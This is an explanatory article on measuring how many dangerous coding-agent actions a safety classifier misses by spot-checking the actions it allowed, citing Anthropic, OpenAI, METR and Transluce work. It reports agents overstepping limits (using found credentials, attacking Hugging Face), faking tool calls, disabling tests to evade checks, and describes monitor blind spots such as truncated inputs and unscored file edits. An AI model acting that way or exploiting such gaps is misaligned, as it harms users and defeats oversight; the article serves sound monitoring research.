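# Sampling the Agent Actions a Threat Classifier Scored as Safe, to Find What It Missed

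## Why a classifier's missed threats lie among the actions it let through

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can run a command, move a file, send a message or change a record in a database. Each tool call is an action. Because a bad action can do damage immediately, some developers place a classifier between the agent and its tools. The classifier, often a language model itself, rates how dangerous each proposed action is and blocks those it rates high. The rest go ahead, and usually nobody looks at them again. In a spot check, reviewers closely read a sample of these unexamined actions and count the threats the classifier missed. Content moderators, lawyers and cancer screening laboratories ran such checks before anyone ran them on AI agents.

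### From an action to a score

A typical guard checks one tool call at a time. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a design in which a language model receives the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps, the full arguments of the proposed call and a description of the tool, but not the agent's reasoning. The model returns Allow or Block before the call runs. If the check fails or times out, the call does not run.

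Other guards return a number. The guard in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals. One comes from fixed rules that check the tool's name and arguments, search for patterns typical of personal data or secrets, and test whether the call reaches an outside target. The other is a language model's risk score, based on the tool name, truncated arguments and the task context.

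A threshold turns a score into a decision. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the system flags an action at 0.7 and lets one at 0.3 through. Raising the threshold generally means fewer false alarms and more missed threats, and lowering it does the reverse. All the actions below the threshold make up the low-scoring pool, and a miss is a real threat in that pool. Among scored actions a miss cannot be anywhere else, since a threat above the threshold is a catch. (Actions that never reached the classifier are a separate gap.)

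### The four outcomes

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 scored actions. This volume is plausible, since Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions between people and agents. The classifier flags 10,000 actions, and reviewers read them all and confirm 100 as threats. Assume for now that the reviewers make no mistakes.

| | Threat | Harmless | Total |
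|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 (catches) | 9,900 (false alarms) | 10,000 |
| Let through | unknown (misses) | 990,000 minus the misses | 990,000 |
| Total | 100 plus the misses | 999,900 minus the misses | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged actions that are threats, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of all threats that the classifier flagged, and the false-negative rate is the share it missed, or one minus recall. The pool miss rate is the share of actions in the low-scoring pool that are threats, and prevalence is the share of all actions that are threats. Calculating precision requires only the top row of the table, but the other four measures depend on the number of missed threats, which nobody has counted.

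In this example the link between the pool miss rate and recall is

recall = 100 ÷ (100 + 990,000 × pool miss rate)

and a few values show how steeply recall falls:

| Threats in the pool | Misses | Recall | False-negative rate | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.010% |
| 1 per 100,000 | about 10 | 91% | 9% | 0.011% |
| 1 per 10,000 | 99 | 50% | 50% | 0.020% |
| 1 per 1,000 | 990 | 9% | 91% | 0.109% |
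| 1 per 100 | 9,900 | 1% | 99% | 1.0% |

If one in every 1,000 actions the classifier let through is a threat, the pool of 990,000 such actions holds 990 threats, compared with the 100 that the classifier caught. The pool is 99 times the size of the flagged set, so it can hold more threats than the classifier caught even when threats in it are very rare.

Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, does not show how many threats a classifier misses. With 990 misses and 9,900 false alarms, the classifier is 98.9% accurate, while one that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate.

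Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) show the same thing on real text in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. The Act, a European Union law, requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation, and the paper argues that "accuracy" there should mean precision and recall. Wei, Zufall and Jia ran a simple keyword filter on about 1.7 million reader comments, of which human annotators had marked some 100,000 as toxic. The filter removed 57,000 comments, 58% of them toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but it caught only 33% of the toxic comments (its recall), and 4.1% of the comments it left up were toxic.

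Papers use different names for these rates. Wei and colleagues use "false negative rate" for the share of toxic comments among those not removed, which is the pool miss rate. At 990 misses in the agent example, the pool miss rate is 0.1% and the false-negative rate is 91%, so a reader who confuses the two will badly misjudge the classifier.

### What a review of flagged actions can measure

Reading the flagged actions measures the classifier's precision, not its recall. Every row of the recall table above fits the same 10,000 reviewed actions and 100 confirmed threats, so even the most careful reading of the flagged set can't show which row is correct. The flagged set is still the obvious first thing to check, because it is small and someone has to read it anyway.

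An audit in economics checked only the items a classifier had flagged. Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, studied pay in job postings that a classifier had sorted into remote and not remote. According to Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, they drew 1,000 postings at random and read the 26 flagged as remote, finding nine of them wrong, but did not read the other 974.

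Of the 26 postings the classifier flagged, 17 were remote jobs, which puts precision at about 65%. Recall could be almost anything, because the other 974 postings went unread. It is 100% if they contain no remote jobs, 65% if they contain nine, and 30% if they contain 40. The audit only needed a false-positive rate, so reading the flagged postings was enough. A later paper by Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron assumed that the classifier had as many misses as false positives, then doubled the misses as a check. Farahat grants that this assumption is natural for a classifier trained on the population it labels, but objects that it could only be confirmed by reading the other 974 postings.

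His own data show how far off it can be. He had a language model label 35,618 LinkedIn postings, 4,787 of which the employers had marked as remote. Judged by the text of the postings, about 95% of the model's flags were right, so someone reviewing only the flagged postings would have passed it. Judged by the employers' markings, it missed 2,637 remote jobs, or 55%. In the tenth of the data where remote work was rarest, it missed 44 of 60, yet those 44 made up only 1.2% of the unflagged postings there. The 55% needs some care because the employers' markings are a different standard from the text. About half of the missed postings did not mention the work arrangement, and the model saw only the text. Even so, the model's high precision did not reveal that it had missed so many jobs.

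Misses are also harder to measure than false alarms because known threats are harder to collect than known harmless cases. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors of AI-written text on essays that applicants had submitted before the release of ChatGPT, so any flag could be treated as a false alarm. The study had no comparable set of essays known to be AI-written, because nobody knew which later applicants had used AI, and it reports that it could not meaningfully estimate false-negative rates.

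### Verification bias

Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias. It arises when a test's result determines who gets the definitive check, and it makes recall (called "sensitivity" in medicine) look too high.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through an invented screening programme. Of 500 people, 100 have an abnormal scan, and 75 of them agree to a biopsy, which finds the disease in 50. The other 400 have a normal scan, but 40 of them get a biopsy anyway, which finds the disease in five. Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%.

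That count doesn't adjust for the share of each group that doctors checked. They checked three quarters of the people with abnormal scans and a tenth of those with normal ones, so each case found in the second group represents about ten. Scaling up both groups gives about 67 cases among people with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal ones. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cases, a sensitivity of 57%.

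Agent monitoring without a spot check is the extreme version of this problem, because every flagged action is verified and no others are. The naive recall is then 100 threats caught out of 100 known, and it would be 100% for any classifier that caught at least one threat. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* (2013) also found the problem outside medicine and software, in research on police officers' ability to recognise drug use. Two of the three studies gave toxicology tests only to people whom the officers had judged to be impaired.

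A subtler form of this problem remains when the known threats come from a source other than the monitor's own flags. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, cites OpenAI's report that its monitor flags every agent transcript that employees had flagged independently. This is a better test than comparing the monitor with its own flags. But as GovAI points out, it is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases, because a threat subtle enough to escape the monitor may well escape them too.

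Verifying some of the cases that tested negative and weighting them up, as in the screening example, corrects the estimate, but the result then depends on a handful of cases. Cronin and Vickers show this by varying the number of diseased people among the 40 with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 57% with five, 77% with two, 87% with one, and 100% with none. They also found a 2004 study of a self-sampling test for human papillomavirus that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because its sample contained no false negatives. One false negative would have lowered the figure to 70%. A sample with no misses supports an upper bound on the pool miss rate, but it does not establish a recall of 100%.

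### Two meanings of low confidence

Someone therefore has to choose actions from the pool and read them. People use the phrase "low-confidence action" for two kinds of action in this pool. One has a low danger score, such as 0.02, which means the classifier rates it as safe with near certainty. The other has a score close to the threshold, such as 0.48 when the threshold is 0.5, which means the classifier is unsure. The classifier let both through, and both belong to the low-scoring pool.

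Some guards handle uncertain cases separately from those they consider safe. The guard in *DreamGuard* (2026) has three outputs: PASS lets an action run, BLOCK prevents it, and HOLD interrupts it when the evidence is weak or when risk has built up over earlier steps. HOLD does nothing about a threat that the guard confidently scores as safe.

Google's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021) uses the older terms "known unknowns" for cases where a model is unsure of the right label and "unknown unknowns" for cases where it is confident and wrong.

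Actions that score just below the threshold are likely to be ambiguous. Examples include a command that deletes a directory that may hold scratch files or the only backup, and an upload to an address the company may have used before. Something about the action raised its score, but not enough for the classifier to flag it.

When a threat scores far below the threshold, the classifier detected nothing suspicious in it. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) traces such errors to a mismatch between a model's training data and the cases it is used on, so a new kind of attack is a likely candidate. Another is harm that doesn't appear in the scorer's input. A scorer that receives truncated arguments, like the one Pan and colleagues use, cannot react to the part that was cut off. Pan and colleagues also argue that guards which judge each step separately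 miss risk that builds up across steps.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta. The classifier missed 15% of a curated set of violations and 46% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in text an agent reads. A good result on one kind of threat is therefore weak evidence about another. The classifier returned only "safe" or "unsafe", so the test did not measure how confident it was when it missed a threat.

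Confident misses are harder to find, mostly because they are so rare. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a hate-speech classifier that is 95% accurate on both hateful and harmless web pages. Fewer than one page in 1,000 is hateful, so a reviewer choosing pages at random would have to read about 20,000 to find one miss. The usual remedy is to read the cases on which the model is least certain, but the paper notes that this steers reviewers away from the confident errors.

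One study paid people to find pages that would fool a classifier, with a bonus that grew with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. For hate speech, the classifier was wrong on 27% of the submitted pages, compared with 9% of a random sample spread evenly over the range of scores. It had rated a quarter of the pages in the first group of errors benign with 100% confidence, while most errors in the random sample lay near the decision boundary. The search shows that confident misses exist and can be found, but it doesn't measure how common they are, because the participants chose what to submit.

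Teams reviewing agent actions have the same incentive to read only those near the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40,000 of the 990,000 actions in the pool score just under the threshold and include 600 of the 990 misses, while the remaining 950,000 include 390. A team that reads 2,000 actions from just under the threshold will find about 30 threats, but if it reads 2,000 from the rest, it will find fewer than one on average. A team that tries to find as many threats per hour as possible will therefore read only actions just under the threshold, and it will find none of the other 390.

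## What finding no threats in a sample of 2,000 low-scoring actions shows

Suppose the team instead picks 2,000 actions uniformly at random from the whole pool of 990,000 low-scoring actions, reads them closely and finds no threats. The team can then rule out, at 95% confidence, a pool miss rate above about 0.15%. But at that rate the classifier would have missed nearly 1,500 threats and caught 100, so finding no threats in the sample is compatible with a recall of only 6%.

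### The upper bound on the pool miss rate

Let p be the pool miss rate. An action picked at random is harmless with probability 1 − p, two such actions are both harmless with probability (1 − p)², and for 2,000 actions

chance of a clean sample = (1 − p)^2000

The formula treats the draws as independent, as if the team put each action back before drawing the next. With 2,000 draws from 990,000 actions, this makes no practical difference. The formula also assumes that the reviewers recognise every threat they read, which is a much bigger assumption.

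As p rises, a clean sample becomes less likely. The upper bound is the value of p at which the chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^2000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2000) ≈ 0.150%, or 1 in 668

Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^2000 = 0.05 gives a simple approximation. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so 2000p ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/2000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n sampled actions include no threats, the 95% upper bound on the threat rate is about 3/n. The approximation is good for any n above about 30.

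The 95% means that if the true rate were 1 in 668 or higher, at most one random sample in 20 would contain no threats. A team that wants to limit this to one sample in 100 has to accept a higher bound of 0.23%, or 1 in 435.

The same formula gives the chance of a clean sample at any true rate:

| True pool miss rate | Misses in the pool | Recall | Chance of a clean sample of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
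| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 1% | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 500 | 1,980 | 5% | 2% |
| 1 in 668 | about 1,480 | 6% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9% | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 50% | 82% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | 91% | 98% |

The clean sample does show that missed threats are not common in this pool. This is useful because classifiers sometimes fail badly for simple reasons, such as a configuration error that cuts off most of the input. If such an error had let through one threat in every 200 actions, a sample of 2,000 would have contained no threats only about once in 23,000 attempts.

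The sample is much less useful for telling a mediocre classifier from a good one. A classifier that misses half of all threats yields a clean sample 82% of the time, and one that misses about a tenth does so 98% of the time. The sample is also unlikely to catch a single catastrophic event. If exactly one of the 990,000 actions copied the customer database to an outside server, the team had a 0.2% chance of drawing it.

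### How many clean reviews would prove good recall

At the upper bound, the pool contains 990,000 × 0.150%, or about 1,480 misses, and recall is 100 ÷ (100 + 1,480), or 6%. This is the worst case consistent with the sample at 95% confidence, and the true recall may be far higher. But the sample doesn't support the claim at a lower confidence level either. If 1 in 2,886 actions in the pool is a missed threat, a sample of 2,000 has a 50% chance of containing none, and recall is still only 23%.

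The bound on recall is weak because the pool is 9,900 times as large as the number of threats caught. If the classifier had caught 1,000 threats in the same traffic, the same clean sample would have put recall at 40% or more. Drawing the 2,000 actions from a larger volume of similar traffic would not raise the bound, because with ten times the pool and ten times the catches, a clean sample would still give 6%.

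To show a recall of at least 90% with 100 threats caught, the team would have to show that the pool contains at most 11 misses, or about 1 in 89,000 actions. By the rule of three, that would take about 267,000 reviews (3 × 89,000) that find no threats.

This somewhat overstates the work, because the rule of three treats the pool as endless, and a sample this large includes a substantial part of it. The team can calculate exactly how many actions it must read to rule out 12 misses by taking the pool's size into account. If it reads a fraction f of the pool, the sample leaves out each miss with probability 1 − f, and all 12 with probability of about (1 − f)^12. That probability falls to 5% when f is 22%, or about 219,000 actions. Reading them at two minutes each would take one person about four years of full-time work, compared with 67 hours for the sample of 2,000.

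| Recall to be shown | Most misses allowed | Clean reviews needed | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 3,300 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 100 | 29,000 | 3% |
| 80% | 25 | 108,000 | 11% |
| 90% | 11 | 219,000 | 22% |
| 95% | 5 | 389,000 | 39% |
| 99% | 1 | 769,000 | 78% |

Even these numbers are optimistic, since they assume that reviewers find no threats in the sample. A classifier with only five misses has a recall of 95% and should pass a test for 90%. But a sample of 219,000 would include at least one of the five misses about 71% of the time, so the classifier would usually fail. A team that wants a good classifier to pass reliably needs a bigger sample, or a test that allows for a few misses in the sample. The team can also review fewer actions by sampling more heavily where misses are more likely and correcting for that in the estimate, as content moderation researchers do.

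### If the sample contains one threat

If the reviewers instead find one threat among the 2,000, the best single estimate of the pool miss rate is 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%. That implies about 495 misses in the pool and a recall of 17%.

For the upper bound, the team now looks for the rate at which a sample of 2,000 would contain no more than one threat 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^2000 + 2000 × p × (1 − p)^1999 = 0.05

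Finding one threat in the sample raises the upper bound surprisingly little, from 0.15% to about 0.24%. The higher bound corresponds to roughly 2,350 misses and a recall of 4%.

Reviewing 2,000 actions can show a team that its classifier is worse than it hoped, but not that it is good. Finding no threats is compatible with a perfect classifier, but even one confirmed threat would be hard to reconcile with a good one. If recall were 90%, the pool would hold 11 missed threats, and the sample would have a 2.2% chance of including any of them. At 95% confidence, finding one implies that the pool holds at least 25 and that recall is no more than about 80%.

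Someone should check any threat a reviewer finds, because a reviewer who mistakes one in 2,000 harmless actions for a threat will average one false alarm per sample. A team that finds a threat also should not keep drawing new samples until one contains no threats and then report only that one. If 1 in 1,000 low-scoring actions is a threat, a single sample has a 14% chance of containing none, but the chance that at least one of five samples contains none is 52%.

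### What a clean sample should do to prior beliefs

The bound is based on the chance of drawing a clean sample at an assumed miss rate. The probability that the pool miss rate is below 0.15%, given a clean sample, also depends on what one believed about the rate beforehand, so the bound does not show that this probability is 95%. Bayes' rule accounts for those beliefs by multiplying the prior probability of each possible rate by the chance of a clean sample at that rate, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 100%.

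Take three people who each consider only four rates possible. The pessimist thinks the classifier is probably poor, the optimist thinks it is probably good, and the undecided person gives every rate the same probability. Each cell shows the belief before and after a clean sample of 2,000:

| Pool miss rate | Recall | Pessimist | Undecided | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 5% | 40% → 3% | 25% → 1% | 2% → under 0.1% |
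| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 40% → 23% | 25% → 7% | 8% → 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 15% → 53% | 25% → 42% | 30% → 29% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% | 5% → 21% | 25% → 50% | 60% → 70% |

After seeing the sample, all three people think a recall below 10% is much less likely. The pessimist's probability for it falls from 80% to 26%, and the undecided person's from 50% to 8%. The sample does much less to distinguish between the two lowest rates, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The optimist thought the lower rate was twice as likely before the sample and thinks it is 2.4 times as likely afterwards, so anyone who ends up confident that recall is around 90% was already leaning that way.

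A prior can also spread its probability evenly over every rate from 0 to 100%. Bayes' rule then yields almost exactly the rule-of-three bound, so under this prior there is about a 95% chance that the true rate is below that bound. But this prior is implausible for a working classifier, since it implies a 99% chance, before any sampling, that more than 1% of the pool consists of threats. The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative that puts more weight near 0 and 100%, gives an upper bound of 0.096%, or about 950 misses. A reasonable change of prior therefore lowers the upper bound by about a third, because a clean sample contains so little information.

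### When reviewers overlook threats

Reviewers miss some threats, so let s be the reviewer sensitivity, the chance that a reviewer recognises a threat. The probability that a sampled action is a threat and the reviewer recognises it is p × s. Replacing p with p × s in the formula divides the upper bound on p by s. At a sensitivity of 50%, the bound doubles from 0.15% to 0.30%, which allows up to about 2,960 misses and a recall as low as 3%.

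A reviewer's sensitivity can drop when it has more to read. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, includes tests of the language model monitors that read agent transcripts inside the company. On a set of 20 hard cases, one monitor caught 87%. When the testers put 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless transcript before each case and another 200,000 after it, the same monitor caught 32%, and a version that did not reason in writing before answering caught 5%. Anthropic notes that the padded test is less like its real set-up, where the monitor runs many times over a single transcript. Still, if a reviewer with a sensitivity of 32% found no threats in a team's 2,000 actions, that result would not rule out a miss rate as high as 0.47% in the pool, or about 4,600 misses.

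Teams seldom know their reviewers' sensitivity, because measuring it requires known threats. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to supply some with *MALT* (2025), a labelled dataset of 10,919 agent transcripts. METR published it because there was a lack of public data from realistic agent work for measuring a monitor's accuracy.

Dividing by s also assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to overlook each threat, which is doubtful when the reviewer and the classifier see the same material. Suppose reviewers recognise 95% of the threats that the classifier missed but a close reading would reveal, while other missed threats sit inside a script that the action runs and that neither the classifier nor the reviewer opens. A clean sample then puts an upper bound of 0.16% on the rate of visible threats but no bound on the rate of hidden ones. Adding reviewers helps find the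 hidden threats only if they look at something the classifier did not.

### Drawing whole sessions

Reviewers often need to see a whole session to judge one action, so they may sample whole sessions and review every action in them. If each session has 50 actions, a sample of 2,000 actions then covers only 40 sessions. *SWE-chat*, a dataset of real coding sessions from open-source developers, contains 355,000 tool calls in 6,000 sessions, or about 59 per session.

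Actions in one session share a user, a task and a set of permissions, so the fiftieth action from the same session adds less information than the first from a new one. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of actions per session and r is the within-session correlation. r is 0 if one threat in a session makes others no more likely, and 1 if each session is either all threats or all harmless actions. With m = 50 and r = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The 2,000 actions then provide about as much information as 185 independent ones (2,000 ÷ 10.8). The upper bound rises to 1.6%, or about 15,900 misses, and the sample no longer rules out a recall below 1%.

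The result is very sensitive to r, which cannot be estimated from a sample without threats. If r is 0.05, the sample is equivalent to 580 independent actions and the bound is 0.5%, but if r is 1, it is equivalent to 40 and the bound is 7.2%. The formula describes the variance of an average, so it gives only a rough figure for a sample without threats.

If the team draws actions one at a time from the whole pool, the chance of finding no threats depends only on how many the pool contains. The bound of 0.15% therefore holds even if all the threats come from one session. The 2,000 actions would come from about 1,900 different sessions. Reviewers can still open the surrounding session for context, as long as they count only the action they drew. This requires more reading per action, but the effective sample size remains 2,000.

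### Later traffic and adversaries who adapt

The bound applies only to the 990,000 actions from which the team drew its sample, not to unscored traffic or next month's actions. Suppose the company then gives its agents a new tool, actions using that tool make up 5% of the next pool, and one in 50 of them is a missed threat. Those actions alone would produce a miss rate of 0.1% across the pool, or 990 misses in a pool of the same size. The earlier sample contained no such actions, so its clean result, though correct, doesn't apply to the new pool.

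The same problem exists within the sampled period. If the team spreads 2,000 reviews evenly over 30 days, it reads about 67 actions per day. Using only one day's reviews, the upper bound on that day's threat rate is 4.4%. A burst of threats lasting an afternoon could easily go unsampled.

One of Anthropic's tests shows how behaviour can be absent from current traffic and appear later. The company trained a model that would insert bugs into code only after working across several separate contexts with the same memory file. An audit missed the problem, but Anthropic's monitoring flagged the harmful behaviour when it occurred. Anthropic says its current internal use would not trigger this behaviour, but a new tool or a new way of running the agent might. Sampling such a model's current traffic would not reveal the behaviour, however large the sample, because it would not yet have occurred.

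An adversary makes this worse, because the pool miss rate then depends on what the adversary knows. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get attacks past Anthropic's monitoring. The monitors caught most of the test attacks in Anthropic's evaluations, but the tester's best strategy escaped them almost every time. A sample of last month's actions would be clean if nobody had used that strategy, even though an attacker who learned it tomorrow could take actions that nearly all land in the low-scoring pool.

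Anthropic argues that the agent traffic its monitoring does not cover probably acts like a fixed reduction in recall, because the model is unlikely to exploit the weaknesses competently unless its prompt describes them. That may be a fair judgement about one model, but it rests on evidence about what the model knows and can do. A random sample of past actions does not support it, because the sample would look the same whether agents were unable to exploit a blind spot or had not tried yet.

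### The closest published checks

The 2,000 clean reviews are a worked example. It is hard to find published spot checks of low-scoring agent actions with a stated sampling method, sample size and count of misses. GovAI reports that Anthropic and OpenAI test their offline monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts built to contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned agent might take. This measures recall on the synthetic attacks, and GovAI warns that the results are informative only if those attacks resemble real ones. A small spot check can't show whether they do, because a clean sample of 2,000 would be nearly certain if recall on real threats were also 90%, and still likely if it were 50%.

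The Anthropic assessment contains a closer example. The company used Claude models to score transcripts from training and from behavioural tests. To check whether these models were overlooking misconduct, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts. A substantial minority of that work used random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not depend on the scores. The researchers "did not observe many important false negatives".

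This is a sensible check, but the result as worded doesn't support an upper bound on the rate of misses. It doesn't include the number of transcripts read or misses found, "many" and "important" are vague, and text searches don't produce random samples. For a sense of scale, suppose the researchers read 180 transcripts, 60 of them chosen at random. Even if all 60 had no misses, the upper bound would be 4.9%, and "not many" suggests that there were some misses. The transcripts also came from training and testing, so the result would not carry over to a classifier that screens actions in ordinary use.

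METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used random sampling to check whether the transcripts METR had received covered the agents involved in an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and coordinated the attack on an improvised message board. METR drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity. The calculation used for a sample with no threats applies here too. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the untraced share is 3% if METR traced all 100 messages, 4.7% if it failed to trace one, and 6.2% if it failed to trace two. The sample therefore justifies "well over 95%" if METR traced every message, but only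 barely if it failed to trace one.

METR also checked what a filter had left out. The agents usually began their messages with "zz", so METR worked with the 1.2 million entries that started that way. METR and an OpenAI researcher also looked at entries from the remaining 18.8 million, which did not appear to be intentional messages. If they had checked 2,000 random entries and found no messages, the filter could still have missed up to about 28,000. It had found about 63,000, so its recall would have been at least 69%. In the running example, a clean sample of the same size shows only that recall is at least 6%. This bound is lower because the classifier caught one threat for every 9,900 actions it let through, while METR's filter found one message for every 300 entries it left out.

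The same investigation shows how unreliable model reviewers can be. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, search about 1,300 transcripts for faked tool calls, where an agent made it look as if it had run a different command. The model found 96 transcripts with clear evidence, but METR came across several more that the model had missed, including one from the agent that set up the main message board. METR therefore expects the true share to be somewhat higher.

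### A published rate of 0.0%

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the research organisation Transluce, lists the rate of severe monitor evasion as 0.0% in 3,671 of Transluce's own transcripts, a result that looks much like a clean sample. Monitor evasion, one of the behaviours the study counted, means that an agent weakens a check on its own work without the user's permission, for example by disabling a test or merging code that needed a review. Transluce rated a case as severe if the consequences were serious or the conduct was flagrant. The study covered about 8,600 coding sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from Transluce staff's use of coding agents.

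That figure means there was either no severe case or one. One case in 3,671 is 0.03%, which rounds to 0.0%, while two would round to 0.1%. If the transcripts were a random sample of similar sessions, the upper bound on the rate of severe cases would be 0.08% (about 1 in 1,200) with no case and 0.13% (about 1 in 770) with one.

These bounds also assume perfect labelling, and a language model did the labelling. Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript against a written rubric, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against every severe verdict and could overturn it. This guards against false alarms but does little to catch missed threats, because the second model did not review transcripts that the first had passed, and the rubric required the judge to treat anything unknown as not severe. Transluce compared the judge's labels with human labels on a small set of transcripts, but measuring its sensitivity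 to such rare behaviour precisely would require many known cases. If the judge detects half of the severe cases, the bounds double to 0.16% and 0.26%.

Transluce acknowledges that many sessions also had no check for the agent to evade. If only a third of the 3,671 sessions had one, the informative sample is about 1,220 sessions, and the upper bound for those sessions is 0.25% even if none of them contained a severe case. Similarly, if four in five of the 2,000 sampled actions were harmless, such as listing the files in a folder, the team examined only 400 actions that could have been threats. The pool could still contain about 1,480 misses, but they would all be among the 198,000 actions capable of harm, at a rate of up to 1 in 134.

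In the SWE-chat sessions, the same judge with the same rubric found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 transcripts. That is at least 14 times the upper bound from Transluce's own traffic, so the internal result would have given far too low an estimate for other developers' agents. One user accounted for 41 of the SWE-chat cases, almost half, possibly because that user's sessions contained explicit rules about code review. A sample without this user would have given a much lower rate.

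The SWE-chat figure also shows how the chance of finding no threats depends on whether reviewers sample sessions or individual actions. A rate of 1.9% is one session in 53. If each of those sessions contained one severe action among about 59, then about one action in 3,100 was severe. A reviewer who drew 2,000 actions at random from that traffic, and recognised every severe one, would still find none about half the time.

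## How Anthropic and OpenAI tested the classifiers that approve coding agents' actions

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents in which a classifier can approve actions in place of the user. Both companies have published tests of how often these classifiers miss dangerous actions. The tests mostly used threats that somebody had noticed or made up, and none counted the threats in a random sample of the actions a classifier had allowed.

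### Which actions the classifiers check

When a coding agent asks permission for every command, users soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of them. In auto mode, a classifier makes these decisions instead. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor have started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283 of Claude Code.

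Many actions never reach that classifier. Claude Code first checks the user's own rules and runs any action that matches an allow rule, such as one that permits the project's tests, though auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. Claude Code then approves read-only actions, such as opening and searching files, and edits to files inside the project. The rest go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. Edits to protected files, such as shell start-up scripts and Claude Code's own settings, go to the classifier even inside the project, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*.

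The classifier works in two stages. First, a language model instructed to err on the side of blocking gives a quick yes or no without reasoning. If it flags the action, the model reasons in writing and makes the final decision; otherwise the action runs. Both stages receive the same input, the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations and the output of its tools, so that neither the agent nor text from a hostile web page can sway the classifier toward approval.

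OpenAI's Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can read files, edit within a set directory and run local commands, but can't use the network. An agent that needs to go beyond the sandbox must request it, and a separate agent grades the request based on what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely impact (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, the main agent keeps the same sandbox and limits, and only the reviewer of its requests changes.

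Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and nobody reviewed them. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer route, and after three it stopped and asked the user. OpenAI cautions that the ratios depend on the use case and the sandbox's setup.

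| | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with Auto-review, per 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unscored traffic | Read-only actions, most file edits inside the project, actions matching an allow rule | 9,280 actions inside the sandbox |
| Low-scoring pool | Actions the classifier judged and allowed, at either stage | 713 approved requests |
| Flagged | Actions the classifier blocked | 7 denied requests |

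Both classifiers return a decision and not a published score, so the low-scoring pool is every action they judged and allowed. The unscored actions are those that ran without reaching a classifier. A threat among them is not a classifier error, but it does the same damage as one a classifier approved, and a spot check of approved actions won't find it.

Each company has a reason for leaving so many actions unscored. A sandbox limits what an action can reach, and Anthropic argues that developers can review edits to project files through version control. The classifier also checks any later command that runs an edited file, and is instructed to judge what the file does. The exemption for edits is still in place. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested auto mode in version 2.1.288 and describes file operations inside the working directory as skipping the classifier.

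### The 52 overeager actions

In March 2026 Anthropic published results for three sets of actions. In an "overeager" action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a login credential it happened to find. Exfiltration means sending private data to an outsider.

| Test set | What the test measured | Stage 1 alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
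| 52 real overeager actions | Threats missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | Threats missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 real calls come closest to the traffic that a spot check would sample. The classifier blocked about 40 and let about 9,960 run. But Anthropic used these calls to measure false alarms, and it reports no count of threats among those that ran. Had perfect reviewers read all 9,960 and found nothing, they could have put an upper bound of 0.03% on the miss rate, or about 1 in 3,300. (Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 include calls that skip the classifier.)

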